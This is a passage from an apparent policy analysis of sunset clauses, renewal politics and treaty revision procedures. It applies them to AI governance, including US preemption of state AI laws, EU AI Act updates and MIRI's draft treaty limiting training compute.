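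American states have tried expiry dates on a large scale, with poor results. Starting in 1976, about half of them passed laws that would close agencies unless they survived a periodic review. The reviews took a lot of work, and Gersen cites the legal scholar Guido Calabresi, who wrote in 1982 that they had removed only trivial regulations.

### Lapse, renewal and permanence

In 1994 Congress banned the manufacture and sale of certain assault weapons for ten years. In March 2004 the Senate voted 52 to 47 to add an extension of the ban to another gun bill, but then voted down the whole bill. President George W. Bush had said he would sign a renewal, but House leaders never brought one to a vote, and the ban lapsed that September. If the ban had been permanent, its opponents would probably have lacked the votes to repeal it.

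The USA PATRIOT Act, which Congress passed six weeks after the attacks of 11 September 2001, gave 16 surveillance provisions an expiry date at the end of 2005. After two short extensions, Congress made 14 of them permanent in March 2006. It gave new expiry dates to the other two, which were among the most disputed. One covered secret orders for business records, and the other covered wiretaps that follow a person from phone to phone. In 2013 Edward Snowden revealed that the government was using the business records provision to collect Americans' phone records in bulk. When that provision came up for renewal in 2015, reformers ended the bulk collection in exchange for keeping the rest. Both provisions lapsed in March 2020.

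Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act lets US agencies intercept the messages of foreigners outside the country without a warrant. The agencies also pick up messages from Americans in touch with those foreigners. Congress created the power in 2008 and renewed it in 2012, 2018 and 2024. It lapsed on 12 June 2026. IBTimes UK's *Trump Administration Accused of Concealing Secret Court Ruling on Warrantless Surveillance* reports that the House had rejected a short extension by 218 votes to 198 the day before, after Democrats, who objected to the acting intelligence director, refused to support it. President Trump has since said he will accept a renewal only together with his elections bill.

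The agencies can keep collecting until March 2027 because a court had already authorised another year of collection. According to Banner and Backbone's *Is a Must-Pass Bill the Only Way to Renew Section 702?*, the new intelligence director told Congress that the lapse had not substantially reduced collection, though he feared that internet companies might start refusing to cooperate.

These outcomes fit the theory in *The Pivotal Politics of Temporary Legislation* that renewal depends on whether the legislators whose agreement is necessary can accept the permanent policy that applies once the temporary one expires. If all of them dislike that fallback, they will agree on something, but any one of them who is content with it can wait for the temporary law to expire. House leaders in 2004 could accept legal sales of assault weapons. In 2006 few legislators wanted all the PATRIOT Act powers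 to disappear, so they bargained over the details. In 2026 the court order made the end of Section 702 tolerable for nine months, even for people who wanted the power back.

Congress's choice between permanence and another fixed term then seems to depend on how much distrust remains. Legislators who let a disputed power become permanent give up their best chance to demand changes to it. But an expiry date only forces a decision. The arguments about an acting official and an elections bill had little to do with whether Section 702 works.

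### The ten-year ban on state AI laws

In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have barred states for ten years from enforcing most laws aimed at AI. This is called federal preemption, in which national law displaces state law on the same subject. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban from the bill.

Supporters called the ban a moratorium, but its ten-year limit would have made it reversible only in a formal sense. Gersen expects people to treat a law with a distant expiry date, such as ten years away, as permanent at first. The limit also has to be short relative to how quickly the technology changes. If AI had a 10% chance each year of changing enough to need new state rules, the chance of this happening before the ban expired would be 65%, compared with 27% for a three-year ban.

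Winter and Bullock, who oppose blocking state laws before federal ones exist, assume that transformative AI may well arrive within ten years. If it does, the ban could have lasted through the whole period in which governments need to prepare. Winter and Bullock would leave confidential reporting to the federal government, because states generally can't process such information securely. But they consider state transparency laws a decent substitute for a federal one, provided that the states keep their requirements similar, and the ban would have removed that substitute without replacing it.

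The proviso matters because companies have a reasonable complaint about rules that differ between states. State legislators introduced 1,134 AI bills in 2025 and enacted 131. Keith reports that in December 2026 Matt Schruers, head of the technology trade group CCIA, argued that some state online safety laws require companies to check users' ages while restricting the personal information they could use to do it. He also argued that states might define AI products differently, and that small firms might withdraw from places where compliance is too difficult.

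CCIA's chief economist estimated that preemption would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) notes that about $561 billion of this is extra tax revenue from faster AI adoption, based on the group's own assumptions. The estimate is therefore weak evidence about what conflicting rules cost. The practical complaints are stronger evidence, but they support a single national standard more than a ban that leaves no standard. Schruers said that preemption "for its own sake is not really an objective".

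### Shorter bans and federal minimums

Quinlan (2025), in *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*, reported in November that Republicans were again promoting similar preemption language. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a team to challenge state AI laws, and made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for some federal broadband money. In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission sought comments on a statement under which federal rules would override state laws like Colorado's wherever they conflict.

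Colorado's governor signed a replacement for the state's AI law in May, before any court had ruled on lawsuits from xAI and the Justice Department, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). EPIC said the new version drops many important safety and testing requirements. If Congress passed a temporary ban on state AI laws, its expiry would not bring back laws that states had replaced in the meantime. *After the sunset* argues more generally that a temporary law can keep affecting people's behaviour after it expires.

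Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan published a draft of the Great American AI Act, with a three-year limit, in June 2026. Under the draft, states could not enforce laws specifically about how companies develop AI models but could still regulate how people use them, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary Great American Artificial Intelligence Act (Discussion Draft)* from Trahan's office. Large developers would have to publish safety plans and submit to outside audits. According to DLA Piper's *US Federal*, these federal duties would also expire after three years.

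What happens if Congress then does nothing depends on both expiry dates:

| | Federal duties end | Federal duties continue |
|---|---|---|
| **States regain their powers** | State laws only (the June draft) | Federal and state laws |
| **States stay blocked** | No laws specific to AI development | Federal law only (the July bill) |

The July bill, the FRONTIER Act, has narrower preemption, covering only new duties on developers to disclose catastrophic risks, undergo audits and report incidents. But the *Section-by-Section Summary FRONTIER Act* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office lists no expiry date for the preemption, although the bill's emergency orders against dangerous models would expire within months.

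State legislators objected even to three years. In June, 203 of them from 42 states signed a letter against the draft, warning that companies would use the provision to challenge other state measures in court, according to Broadband Breakfast. Doug Fiefia, a Utah Republican who signed the letter, told a panel in December that three years "is a lifetime in AI".

On 19 November Trahan proposed "floor preemption" instead, under which federal law would override only state laws that protect people less than it does. A state could then respond to a new danger without waiting for an expiry date. But companies would still face different rules in different states, and somebody would have to decide which laws are more protective. Congress had passed none of these proposals by early December 2026, and neither Fiefia nor EPIC's director expected a comprehensive federal law within a year.

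### What the European Union can change without a new law

The EU's AI Act has no general expiry date. It schedules reviews and lets the European Commission, the EU's executive, update parts of the law. As adopted in 2024, the Act requires the Commission to consider every year whether to change the lists of high-risk uses and banned practices. By August 2028, the Commission must evaluate, among other things, whether the high-risk list needs new subject areas. By August 2029, and every four years after that, it must report on the Act as a whole and propose amendments where appropriate.

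The Commission can itself add a high-risk use within an area already on the list, such as employment or education, if the risk is at least as great as that of the existing entries. It can also remove a use that no longer poses a significant risk, provided that this doesn't lower the overall level of protection. The European Parliament or the Council, which represents the member governments, can block either change within three months, or six if they extend the period.

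The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations. The Commission can raise or lower this threshold. The FRONTIER Act would let officials raise its threshold but not lower it, and SB 1047 fixed its cost threshold in the text of the bill.

These powers last for five years from August 2024 and then renew for another five unless Parliament or the Council objects, whereas an ordinary sunset clause ends a power unless legislators renew it. Automatic renewal lets the EU keep updating the rules even if its legislators are busy or divided. Either body can also revoke the powers at any time.

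Only new legislation can change the Act's definition of an AI system, add a banned practice or add a high-risk area. Winter and Bullock quote an assessment that the Act's "core definitional frameworks remain frozen". For example, the rules for general-purpose AI apply to models rather than to the companies that make them, so it is often unclear whether altering a model creates a new one to which separate duties apply. In July 2025 the Commission issued guidelines, which can clarify a definition but not change it. They set out a rough test under which an altered model usually counts as new if the alteration used more than a third of the original training computation.

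### Whether the 2026 postponement was learning or retreat

The EU AI Act's main duties for high-risk uses, such as software that screens job applicants, were due to start on 2 August 2026. Those for AI inside regulated products, such as medical devices, were due a year later. In 2026 the EU passed an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, that moved these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028.

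By then the EU knew that the technical standards for compliance were late and that several countries had not yet set up authorities to enforce the rules. If the rules had applied on schedule, companies would have had to guess how to comply. The Omnibus also banned using AI to make non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material, so it did not only weaken the law.

But delays in writing standards are not evidence that hiring software is less harmful than legislators thought in 2024. The EU had learned about its own readiness but little about the danger. It was also under pressure to help its companies compete. Winter and Bullock quote Mario Draghi's review of European competitiveness, which urged the EU to refocus on "closing the innovation gap with the US and China". On this evidence, the postponement was a reasonable response to poor preparation, and the EU's wish to compete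 made it easier to accept.

The Commission first proposed that the duties start a set time after it confirmed that standards and other support were ready, with the new dates as the latest possible start. This would have made it easier to tell whether a delay reflected learning or retreat. Parliament and the Council chose fixed dates instead, which are easier for companies to plan around but do not depend on readiness. If legislators postpone the duties again in 2027 even though the standards are finished, that delay will be hard to describe as learning.

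Some effects of the delay can't be undone. The Act generally exempts high-risk systems that are already on the market when the duties begin, until their makers significantly change the design. A later start therefore gives companies another 12 or 16 months to introduce systems that may stay exempt for years.

Legislators rewrote the Act's timetable in 2026 because a deadline was approaching and too few people were ready for it. The scheduled reviews had little to do with this, and the first full report on the Act is not due until 2029.

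### Choosing the terms

A good length for a temporary law depends on how quickly it goes out of date and how much effort a renewal takes. Suppose a rule is right when it passes and has a fixed chance each year of becoming outdated. An outdated rule does 10 units of harm a year, nobody corrects it until it expires, and each renewal costs 6 units in legislative effort. The average yearly loss is then:

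| Length of term | 5% chance of becoming outdated each year | 20% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 6.0 | 6.0 |
| 3 years | 2.5 | 3.9 |
| 5 years | 2.2 | 4.5 |
| 10 years | 2.6 | 6.1 |

The best term is five years for the slowly changing subject and three years for the quickly changing one. For the latter, a ten-year term is slightly worse than a one-year term. These figures assume that legislators correct the rule at each renewal. If they often renew it without reviewing it, or let good rules lapse by accident, short terms become less attractive.

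Reviewers should not be people whose powers or profits depend on the outcome, and they need evidence about the effects of both too much regulation and too little. The Great American AI Act draft would have the Government Accountability Office, which investigates for Congress, report on federal rules that hold back AI innovation. The official summary lists no matching study of harms that the blocked state laws might have prevented, so when the three years ended, Congress would know more about the drawbacks of regulation than about its benefits.

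The evidence also has to be public before the vote. In March 2026 the court that oversees Section 702 reportedly found that search filters were letting analysts reach Americans' messages without the approvals and records the law requires. The law required the government to publish the ruling or a summary by 13 September. In late October two senators complained that it had still released nothing, and accused it of trying to win a renewal while keeping Congress and the public uninformed. IBTimes UK reports that eight days after the ruling, an official fact sheet put the FBI's compliance in its searches for Americans' data at 98.9%. A sunset clause could discourage such secrecy by ending a power early if the agency that uses it misses the deadline for publishing the evidence. Much of the evidence about AI belongs to developers, so the clause would also have to give reviewers access to it.

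If legislators don't vote on whether a provision of an AI law continues, the outcome should go against whoever could gain by delaying the vote. An emergency power over AI companies should lapse, because officials may want to keep it. The FRONTIER Act takes this approach with its emergency orders. Each order would have to state the conditions for lifting it, and the commerce secretary would have to lift it once the developer met them. A duty to report dangerous incidents should continue until legislators repeal it, because the companies it covers could otherwise escape it by delaying a vote. By the same reasoning, a ban on state AI laws should expire, while the federal duties that came with it should continue.

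A grace period after expiry can prevent sudden disruption, but it weakens the pressure to decide, as the court order did for Section 702. Supporters in Congress now want to attach the renewal to a bill that has to pass, such as the annual defence bill. Reform groups object that this would prevent a separate vote on whether the FBI should need a warrant to search for Americans' messages. Congress could promise a similar vote when it passes a temporary AI law, though either house could later change its rules to avoid holding it.

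## How existing treaties adjust to new knowledge

A legislature can usually amend its own law by majority vote, but a change to a treaty normally binds only the states that ratify it, and ratification can take years. Negotiators who expected to learn more have therefore given some treaties an adjustment mechanism, which lets the parties change what the treaty requires without renegotiating and re-ratifying it. Other treaties end on a set date, call for new pledges every few years, or let a state leave.

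### Majority votes that bind everyone

The *Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1987) limits chemicals that damage the part of the atmosphere that blocks ultraviolet light. Its parties can change the limits on any chemical the treaty already covers. They have to circulate a proposal at least six months before the meeting and try to reach consensus. If they can't, the change needs two thirds of the votes, including a majority of the developing countries voting and a majority of the other parties voting. It binds every party, even those that voted against it, and normally takes effect six months after the UN formally notifies them.

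The parties began to use this power within three years. The original text required richer countries to halve their use of CFCs, the chemicals then common in refrigerators and spray cans, from July 1998. In 1990 the parties agreed to end CFC use in those countries by 2000, and in 1992 they moved the deadline up to 1996. In 2007 they moved up developing countries' phase-out of HCFCs, a less harmful substitute, from 2040 to 2030. An adjustment can also loosen a rule. In 2018 the parties allowed small amounts of HCFCs for a few uses, such as making rocket engines and treating burns.

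Adding a new chemical takes longer, because it requires an amendment that binds only the states that ratify it. The parties added HFCs in Kigali in October 2016. HFCs warm the climate but don't damage the ozone layer, and companies had adopted them largely to replace the chemicals the treaty was phasing out. The Kigali Amendment took effect in January 2019, but the United States did not ratify it until October 2022. Once a state ratifies the amendment, the parties can adjust that state's HFC limits by the same majority vote, so they need the slow procedure only once for each group of chemicals.

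The parties have to base both kinds of change on expert assessments. They review the limits at least every four years, after appointing panels of experts who have up to a year to report. One panel now studies the ozone layer, another the effects of losing it, and a third technology and costs. The third includes engineers from the industries that use the chemicals, who know whether a substitute works. The panels don't set the limits, but a government that opposes a cut has to explain why it disagrees with them.

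A state that loses a vote can leave the treaty, but only after a year's notice. Since an adjustment usually takes effect after six months, the new limit would bind that state for a while even if it gave notice immediately. The parties have adopted adjustments by consensus, though the possibility of a vote gives a government less reason to hold out.

The ozone treaties have worked well. The United Nations (2018) reported in its handbook on them that the ozone layer was healing and should recover by around mid-century.

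### Silence as consent

The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN agency for shipping, has a different way of avoiding slow ratification. Under the 1960 version of the SOLAS convention on ship safety, an amendment took effect only if two thirds of the parties formally accepted it. Governments adopted six sets of amendments between 1966 and 1973, and none ever received enough acceptances.

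The 1974 version of the International Convention for the Safety of Life at Sea introduced tacit acceptance, under which a government that does nothing counts as accepting an amendment. Two thirds of the parties voting in a committee of the International Maritime Organization can adopt an amendment to most of the technical rules. The amendment counts as accepted after two years, or a shorter period of at least one year if they choose, unless more than a third of the parties object, or parties that together have at least half of the world's merchant shipping by tonnage. It takes effect six months later for every party that has not objected.

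If 30% of governments accepted an amendment promptly, 10% objected and 60% did nothing, the amendment would fail under the 1960 rule but take effect for 90% of the parties under the 1974 rule.

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, governments used this procedure to add a security code for ships and ports. They adopted it in December 2002, and it took effect in July 2004. IMO's *International Convention for the Safety of Life at Sea (SOLAS), 1974* lists other additions, including rules for ships in polar waters (from 2017) and for ships carrying industrial workers (from 2024).

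Governments are less willing to treat silence as consent when a rule would cost a great deal. In October 2025 they considered pricing ships' greenhouse gas emissions under MARPOL, a marine pollution treaty that also uses tacit acceptance. BIMCO (2025), a shipowners' association, reports that some governments thought an economic measure went beyond MARPOL's purpose, although the IMO's lawyers had advised that the parties could adopt it. Many governments supported a proposal to require explicit acceptance instead. King & Spalding's *Impacts of Postponed IMO Vote on Global Carbon Pricing Rules on Shipping* reports that some also objected to letting the IMO's staff define important parts of the rules later.

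The United States threatened supporters of the IMO Net-Zero Framework with port fees and visa restrictions. Governments then voted 57 to 49 to adjourn for a year, according to DNV's *Decision on the IMO Net-Zero Framework delayed for one year*. A limit on training AI models would probably meet similar resistance, because it could affect whole industries and countries.

### Lists that are easier to change than the treaty

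The Chemical Weapons Convention bans any toxic chemical that someone intends to use as a weapon, whether or not the chemical appears on a list. An annex lists particular chemicals that states must declare and open to inspection. The parties can change this annex much more easily than the main text. A single opposing vote defeats an amendment to the main text, and even without opposition, every state that voted for the amendment must ratify it.

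To change the annex, a state sends a proposal to the head of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), who has 60 days to evaluate it. A council of 41 states has 90 days from receiving the proposal to make a recommendation. If it recommends the change and no party objects within another 90 days, the change is approved. If any party objects, all the parties decide at their next conference, by a two-thirds majority if they can't reach consensus. The change binds all parties 180 days after the OPCW notifies them of its approval.

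In March 2018 attackers in the English city of Salisbury poisoned a former Russian spy with a Novichok, one of a group of nerve agents developed by Soviet scientists. That October the United States, Canada and the Netherlands proposed adding Novichoks to the Chemical Weapons Convention's Annex on Chemicals. Russia objected at first but relented after making its own proposal, according to TribLive's *Chemical weapons watchdog adds novichok to banned list*. The parties adopted both proposals by consensus in November 2019, and the changes took effect on 7 June 2020 (OPCW, 2020), almost 20 months after the first proposal. UNIDIR's *Adding Novichok Nerve Agents to the CWC Annex on Chemicals* (2022) treats this as an important example of cooperation at a time when the parties were accusing one another of breaking the treaty.

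These were the first chemicals the parties had added since the treaty took effect in 1997, as Chemistry World notes. The Soviet chemist Vil Mirzayanov had publicly exposed the Novichok programme in 1992, but no government proposed listing the chemicals until after the Salisbury attack, so the legal steps weren't the main reason for the delay.

A list can also omit a chemical very similar to those on it. In August 2020, two months after the change took effect, somebody poisoned the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny with a related nerve agent. The OPCW found that the agent was not on the list. Inspectors use the list to know what to look for, but the treaty's general ban on toxic chemicals as weapons still covered the agent.

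### Fixed terms and renewal

In the 1960s the United States and the Soviet Union wanted a permanent treaty to stop the spread of nuclear weapons. West Germany and Italy did not want to give up such weapons forever before they knew how the treaty would work. The negotiators compromised by giving the Non-Proliferation Treaty a term of 25 years, after which its parties would decide by majority whether to extend it indefinitely or for one or more fixed periods.

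The political scientist Barbara Koremenos uses this case in *Loosening the Ties that Bind* (2001). In her model, governments are unsure how an agreement will divide the gains from cooperation. A fixed term lets them see how it works and then renegotiate, which is more attractive when they are more uncertain. It is less attractive if renegotiating is burdensome, or if random events make the agreement's effects hard to identify. In later work on random samples of treaties, Koremenos found that fixed terms are common and that states facing more uncertainty are more likely to choose them.

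Governments might learn less from a short AI agreement than they hope. They would be very uncertain at the start, which favours a fixed term followed by renegotiation. But if AI progress slowed during the agreement, they might not know whether the limits or technical difficulties were the cause, unless they had also agreed to collect evidence that could distinguish the two.

In May 1995 the parties extended the Non-Proliferation Treaty indefinitely without a vote. States without nuclear weapons obtained stronger five-yearly reviews and a promise to complete a nuclear test ban treaty by 1996. Governments finished the test ban treaty that year, but it has never entered into force, and the reviews of 2005, 2015 and 2022 ended without an agreed final document. If the parties had chosen another 25-year term, the states without nuclear weapons would have kept a chance to bargain again in 2020.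 They would also have risked losing a treaty that protects them from nuclear-armed neighbours.

New START, which limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed long-range nuclear warheads each, had a ten-year term from February 2011. The two countries could extend it by up to five years, and in 2021 they extended it by the full five. The treaty ended on 5 February 2026.

By then Russia had stopped exchanging data and allowing inspections, although both countries said they were still observing the limits. China had an estimated 600 warheads, and the Pentagon expected it to have 1,000 by 2030, according to Kyiv Independent's *New START expires, frees US, Russia from decades of nuclear arms restrictions* (2026). Fox News' *No limits, no inspections* (2026) quotes the American official responsible for arms control as saying that a treaty with only one nuclear power was "simply inappropriate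 in 2026".

President Trump wanted a better treaty that included China. China refused to join until the United States and Russia made large cuts. In the podcast episode *(Just Like) New START is Over*, Lewis and Stein (2026) mentioned reports of a handshake deal between the United States and Russia to do nothing drastic for six months while they talked. When the six months were up, the Russian newspaper Kommersant reported that there was no dialogue, that the United States had not accepted Russia's offer to keep the main limits for a time, and that Russia saw no point in making new proposals.

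As with temporary laws in Congress, renewal depended partly on whether those who had to agree could accept letting the treaty lapse. In 1995 most governments feared that any country would then be free to build nuclear weapons, whereas in 2026 the American government preferred having no limits to keeping the old ones. The expiry date gave the United States a chance to respond to China's growing arsenal, but it did not make a replacement easier to negotiate.

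### Pledges that countries write themselves

The 2015 Paris Agreement on climate change lets each country decide how much to cut its own emissions. Each country must submit a new pledge every five years, which is meant to be more ambitious than the last. The parties also review their collective progress every five years, starting in 2023, so that each country can consider the results before its next pledge. A country can strengthen its pledge at any time without asking anyone else to vote or ratify. If solar power becomes cheaper than expected, for example, it can promise larger cuts straight away.

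This flexibility helped nearly every country to join, but it also makes the pledges weak. A country has to submit a pledge and take steps towards it, but has no legal duty to achieve the target. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) reports that by September 2025 only 57 of 194 parties had submitted the pledges due that February. A UN assessment in 2025 estimated that even if countries kept their pledges, the world would warm by 2.3 to 2.5°C this century, above the agreement's goal of well below 2°C.

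Pledges of this kind would probably be even weaker for AI. A country that cuts its emissions more than its neighbours do may pay more for energy for a while, but one that slows AI development alone might fall permanently behind a rival, so it would have little reason to make an ambitious pledge.

### The right to leave

The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972 limited American and Soviet defences against nuclear missiles. It had no end date, but either country could leave with six months' notice if it decided for itself that "extraordinary events" related to the treaty's subject had endangered its "supreme interests".

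The negotiators also agreed that if someone invented missile defences based on new physical principles, the two countries would discuss limits on them. In 1985 the Reagan administration, which wanted to develop lasers and other weapons in space, claimed that the treaty allowed it to build and test such systems. Several senators who examined the negotiating record disagreed. The agreement to discuss limits later had left the two countries free to dispute which rules applied until then.

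In December 2001 President George W. Bush gave notice that the United States would withdraw from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty. He argued that the treaty prevented the country from defending itself against missile attacks by terrorists and hostile states, and that relations with Russia had changed since the Cold War. Russia called the decision a mistake but could not stop it, and the treaty ended in June 2002.

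The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987, which banned a class of land-based missiles, had the same kind of withdrawal clause. Its inspections ended in 2001, as the treaty provided. In 2014 the United States accused Russia of testing a banned missile, which Russia denied. The United States withdrew in 2019. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis, Barnett and colleagues, 2025) uses the INF Treaty as an example of how an agreement of unlimited duration can end when a party leaves.

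A cautious government may be more willing to join a treaty it can leave if its judgment changes, but other countries then have to prepare for its departure. North Korea announced its withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty in January 2003 and tested a nuclear weapon less than four years later. The treaty requires three months' notice, which was too short for other governments to prevent the test.

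Most treaties require more than four months' notice before a country can withdraw. By Finke's account, four months would rank at only the 28th percentile among 86 agreements that Koremenos and Allison Nau studied. Longer notice gives the other parties more time to respond, but it also keeps a country bound to a rule it may consider dangerous.

Finke surveyed treaties including the ABM, Paris and ozone agreements, and found that none specified conditions under which the whole treaty would end because it had achieved its purpose. They mostly dealt with states that wanted to leave early. This omission matters little for a ban on chemical weapons, which nobody expects to become unnecessary, but people who support a temporary pause on AI development need to know what would end it.

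### Legal tools for agreements made before advanced AI

In *Stable Agreements in Turbulent Times* (2019), a report for the Centre for the Governance of AI, Cullen O'Keefe considers how people could make lasting agreements before advanced AI transforms the world. If they knew all the possible outcomes but not which would occur, they could write a rule for each. But they might not know what the possibilities are, and the future might be so unfamiliar that their rules would make little sense. O'Keefe therefore recommends that they now set standards for certain later decisions and agree to be bound by those decisions.

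The report examines five legal tools:

- **Options.** One party makes an offer that it can't withdraw, and the other can accept it later. A developer could, for example, give a public fund the right to buy some of its shares at a fixed price.
- **Impossibility doctrines.** The general law of contracts or treaties releases the parties if circumstances change drastically.
- **Standards.** The parties use a flexible term, such as "reasonable precautions", instead of listing every precaution.
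- **Renegotiation.** Certain events release the parties from a duty, and they are expected to agree on a new one.
- **Third-party resolution.** A court or arbitrator makes a binding decision when the parties disagree.

Treaty law makes it very hard for a state to leave a treaty on the grounds that circumstances have changed. In 1977 Hungary and Czechoslovakia agreed to build a system of dams on the Danube. Hungary later abandoned its part and argued that the fall of communism, the project's poor economic prospects and new environmental knowledge had released it from the treaty. The International Court of Justice rejected this argument in 1997 because the changes had not radically transformed what the treaty required, and the parties could have foreseen that environmental knowledge would develop. It told Hungary and Slovakia, which had taken over Czechoslovakia's part in the treaty, to negotiate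 a solution that took account of current environmental standards. Governments that expect to learn more about AI should therefore write a revision procedure into their treaties and not count on changed circumstances to release them.

A reader objected that making agreements easier to change could make matters worse, because if one group becomes much more powerful after developing advanced AI, everyone else will want to be confident that it will keep its earlier promises. O'Keefe replied that the tools determine what an agreement requires in new circumstances and don't change the agreement itself. But he accepted that a powerful party might exploit the flexibility, and that in some cases this risk would be reason enough to avoid flexible agreements.

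An invented example shows when the objection succeeds. Suppose a fixed agreement has a 70% chance of still suiting the circumstances when it matters, and is worth 100 units to the weaker party if it does and nothing if it doesn't. A revisable agreement would always suit the circumstances and be worth 100, unless the other party had become dominant and used the revision procedure to rewrite it, in which case it would be worth 20. If a dominant party would obey a fixed agreement, the weaker party should prefer a revisable one only if the chance that the other party becomes dominant and rewrites it is below 37.5%.

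But a dominant party might ignore a fixed agreement too. If there is a 50% chance that it would ignore the agreement and leave the weaker party with the same 20, the limit rises to about 55%. If it would certainly ignore the agreement, the revisable agreement is better whenever there is any chance that neither party becomes dominant. The objection is therefore strongest when the dominant party would respect the letter of its agreements but use any legal means to change them in its favour.

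Who can revise a treaty also matters. Under the original ozone treaty, the two-thirds majority needed for an adjustment had to represent at least half of the parties' total consumption of the controlled chemicals, so the largest consumers together could block one. A 1990 amendment replaced this condition with separate majorities of developing countries and of all other parties, according to the text published by UNEP, the UN's environment programme, so neither group can now outvote the other. By contrast, the right to leave is most valuable to a country that can manage without its partners, and an AI agreement could make a country with a secret lead much better able to do so.

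### What quick revision relied on

The treaty procedures for ozone, shipping and chemical weapons worked best for responding to technical change. They let the parties make important changes within months or a few years without reopening the rest of each treaty.

| Change | Adopted | Took effect | Whom it bound at first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faster end to CFCs | June 1990 | March 1991 | All parties |
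| Ship security code | December 2002 | July 2004 | All parties that had not objected |
| Limits on HFCs | October 2016 | January 2019 | Only parties that had ratified |
| Novichoks on the chemical weapons list | November 2019 | June 2020 | All parties |

Even the fastest of these changes took effect six months after the parties had agreed on it. If open-weight AI models are only about four months behind the best closed ones, a new limit could take effect after a dangerous ability had already appeared in a model that anyone can download. An AI treaty would need a faster procedure for emergencies. MIRI's *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* would let an official change some limits immediately for 30 days. A faster procedure would help only if governments could agree on the new limit.

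The ozone panels could tell governments how the effects of different cuts compare, because scientists can estimate how much damage a kilogram of each chemical does relative to a kilogram of a standard CFC. AI has no comparable measure of danger. The amount of computation used in training is easy to quantify, but two models trained with the same amount can differ greatly in what they can do. Even when METR and Anthropic examined the same company's research, they disagreed about whether it had crossed a threshold. An expert panel on AI could still report where its members disagree, but governments would find it easier to dismiss a limit that the experts disputed.

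Substitutes made the cuts in CFCs affordable. DuPont, the largest producer, announced in 1988 that it would stop making them, and companies found other chemicals and methods for most uses. Many users of AI would also have substitutes, since a hospital or school could keep using an older model. But a company or army that wants to be ahead of its rivals can't substitute a weaker model for a stronger one, so a treaty that limits the most capable systems would require it to give up the lead.

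Governments could also find out whether others were complying. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of one banned CFC had risen by about a quarter since 2012, and in 2019 they traced much of the increase to eastern China. Emissions then fell quickly. Similarly, governments can inspect foreign ships in their ports and detain unsafe ones. Inspectors could count AI chips and measure a data centre's power use, but they would need access to the computers' activity to learn what the chips were doing, and companies and governments want to keep that activity secret.

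Nuclear weapons are closer to AI in what a country might gain by cheating or leaving. In their nuclear arms treaties, the United States and Russia did not let a majority of other states change their limits, and they kept the right to withdraw. Governments that thought AI could decide the balance of power would probably want the same protections. They might accept majority votes on testing methods or reporting forms long before accepting them on how powerful a model each country could train.

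## How draft AI treaties could be changed, relaxed or left

Some researchers have drafted treaties that would limit how powerful a model each country could train. One of the most detailed is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, published in November 2025 by the governance team of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). MIRI, an American organisation, expects superintelligence built with present methods to end in catastrophe. Its draft would stop developers from training more capable general AI models, possibly for decades, until people knew how to build superintelligence safely. MIRI's team concedes that governments don't yet have the political will to sign it.

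### What the MIRI agreement would limit

The United States and China would lead the agreement and try to bring in every other country. The rules for a training run depend on how many arithmetic operations it uses:

- Below 10²² operations, developers need no permission.
- Between 10²² and 10²⁴, inspectors monitor the run, and developers may use only methods on an approved list.
- Above 10²⁴, nobody may train a model.
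- Nobody may use more than 10²³ operations on post-training, which means further training of an existing model.

The upper limit is about a third of the computation used to train DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model that was close to the state of the art in 2025. People could keep using existing models.

The draft is inconsistent about training runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations. Its legal text requires written approval from both American and Chinese inspectors, but its notes mention only a duty to report. MIRI's *Summary* repeats the approval requirement, which would let either country stop training runs of this size anywhere in the coalition.

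Any cluster of chips more powerful than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a declared facility open to inspectors. Sixteen H100s take about a week to perform 10²² operations and two years to perform 10²⁴, so training a prohibited model on a small unmonitored cluster would be slow.

### Who could change the rules

An Executive Council, at first just the United States and China, would govern the agreement by consensus. A technical body would update definitions and computing limits, but either country could veto its decisions. If waiting would pose a security risk, the head of the technical body could immediately change the computing limits, the permitted size of unmonitored clusters or the boundaries of banned research. An emergency change would end after 30 days unless the council approved it.

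The two governments on the council could also amend the main text by consensus, changing the rules for everyone. Other countries could suggest amendments and attend a review conference every three years, but they would have no vote.

The agreement would have no end date. A country could leave with 12 months' notice if it decided that extraordinary events had endangered its supreme interests. During those months it would have to give up or destroy its larger chip clusters and its advanced chipmaking equipment. The remaining members could still impose sanctions on it, or attack its data centres as a last resort, if they had credible evidence that it was trying to build superintelligence. A government that left would therefore not regain the freedom it had before it joined.

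These terms might work against a small country, but nobody could easily make the United States or China destroy its own data centres unless AI systems could one day enforce the treaty. MIRI's team mentions stronger measures, such as letting either country permanently shut down the other's chips, but leaves them out of the draft.

An earlier version accompanied the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. Its Article XV has the same unlimited duration and 12 months' notice. But under its Article XIV, a majority of the council could approve new definitions and technical rules. Any country could propose an amendment to the main text, and any party could defeat it by objecting. An amendment recommended by the council would be approved if no party objected within 90 days.

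If each council member has an independent 80% chance of supporting a sensible change, two members with vetoes would adopt it 64% of the time. Five members with vetoes would adopt it only 33% of the time, but five voting by majority would adopt it 94% of the time. However, a majority that overruled the United States or China might drive that country out of the treaty. Amendments to the book's version would also be hard to pass. If 100 countries joined and each had an independent 1% chance of objecting, at least one would object and block an amendment 63% of the time.

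### If a better algorithm makes the limit too high

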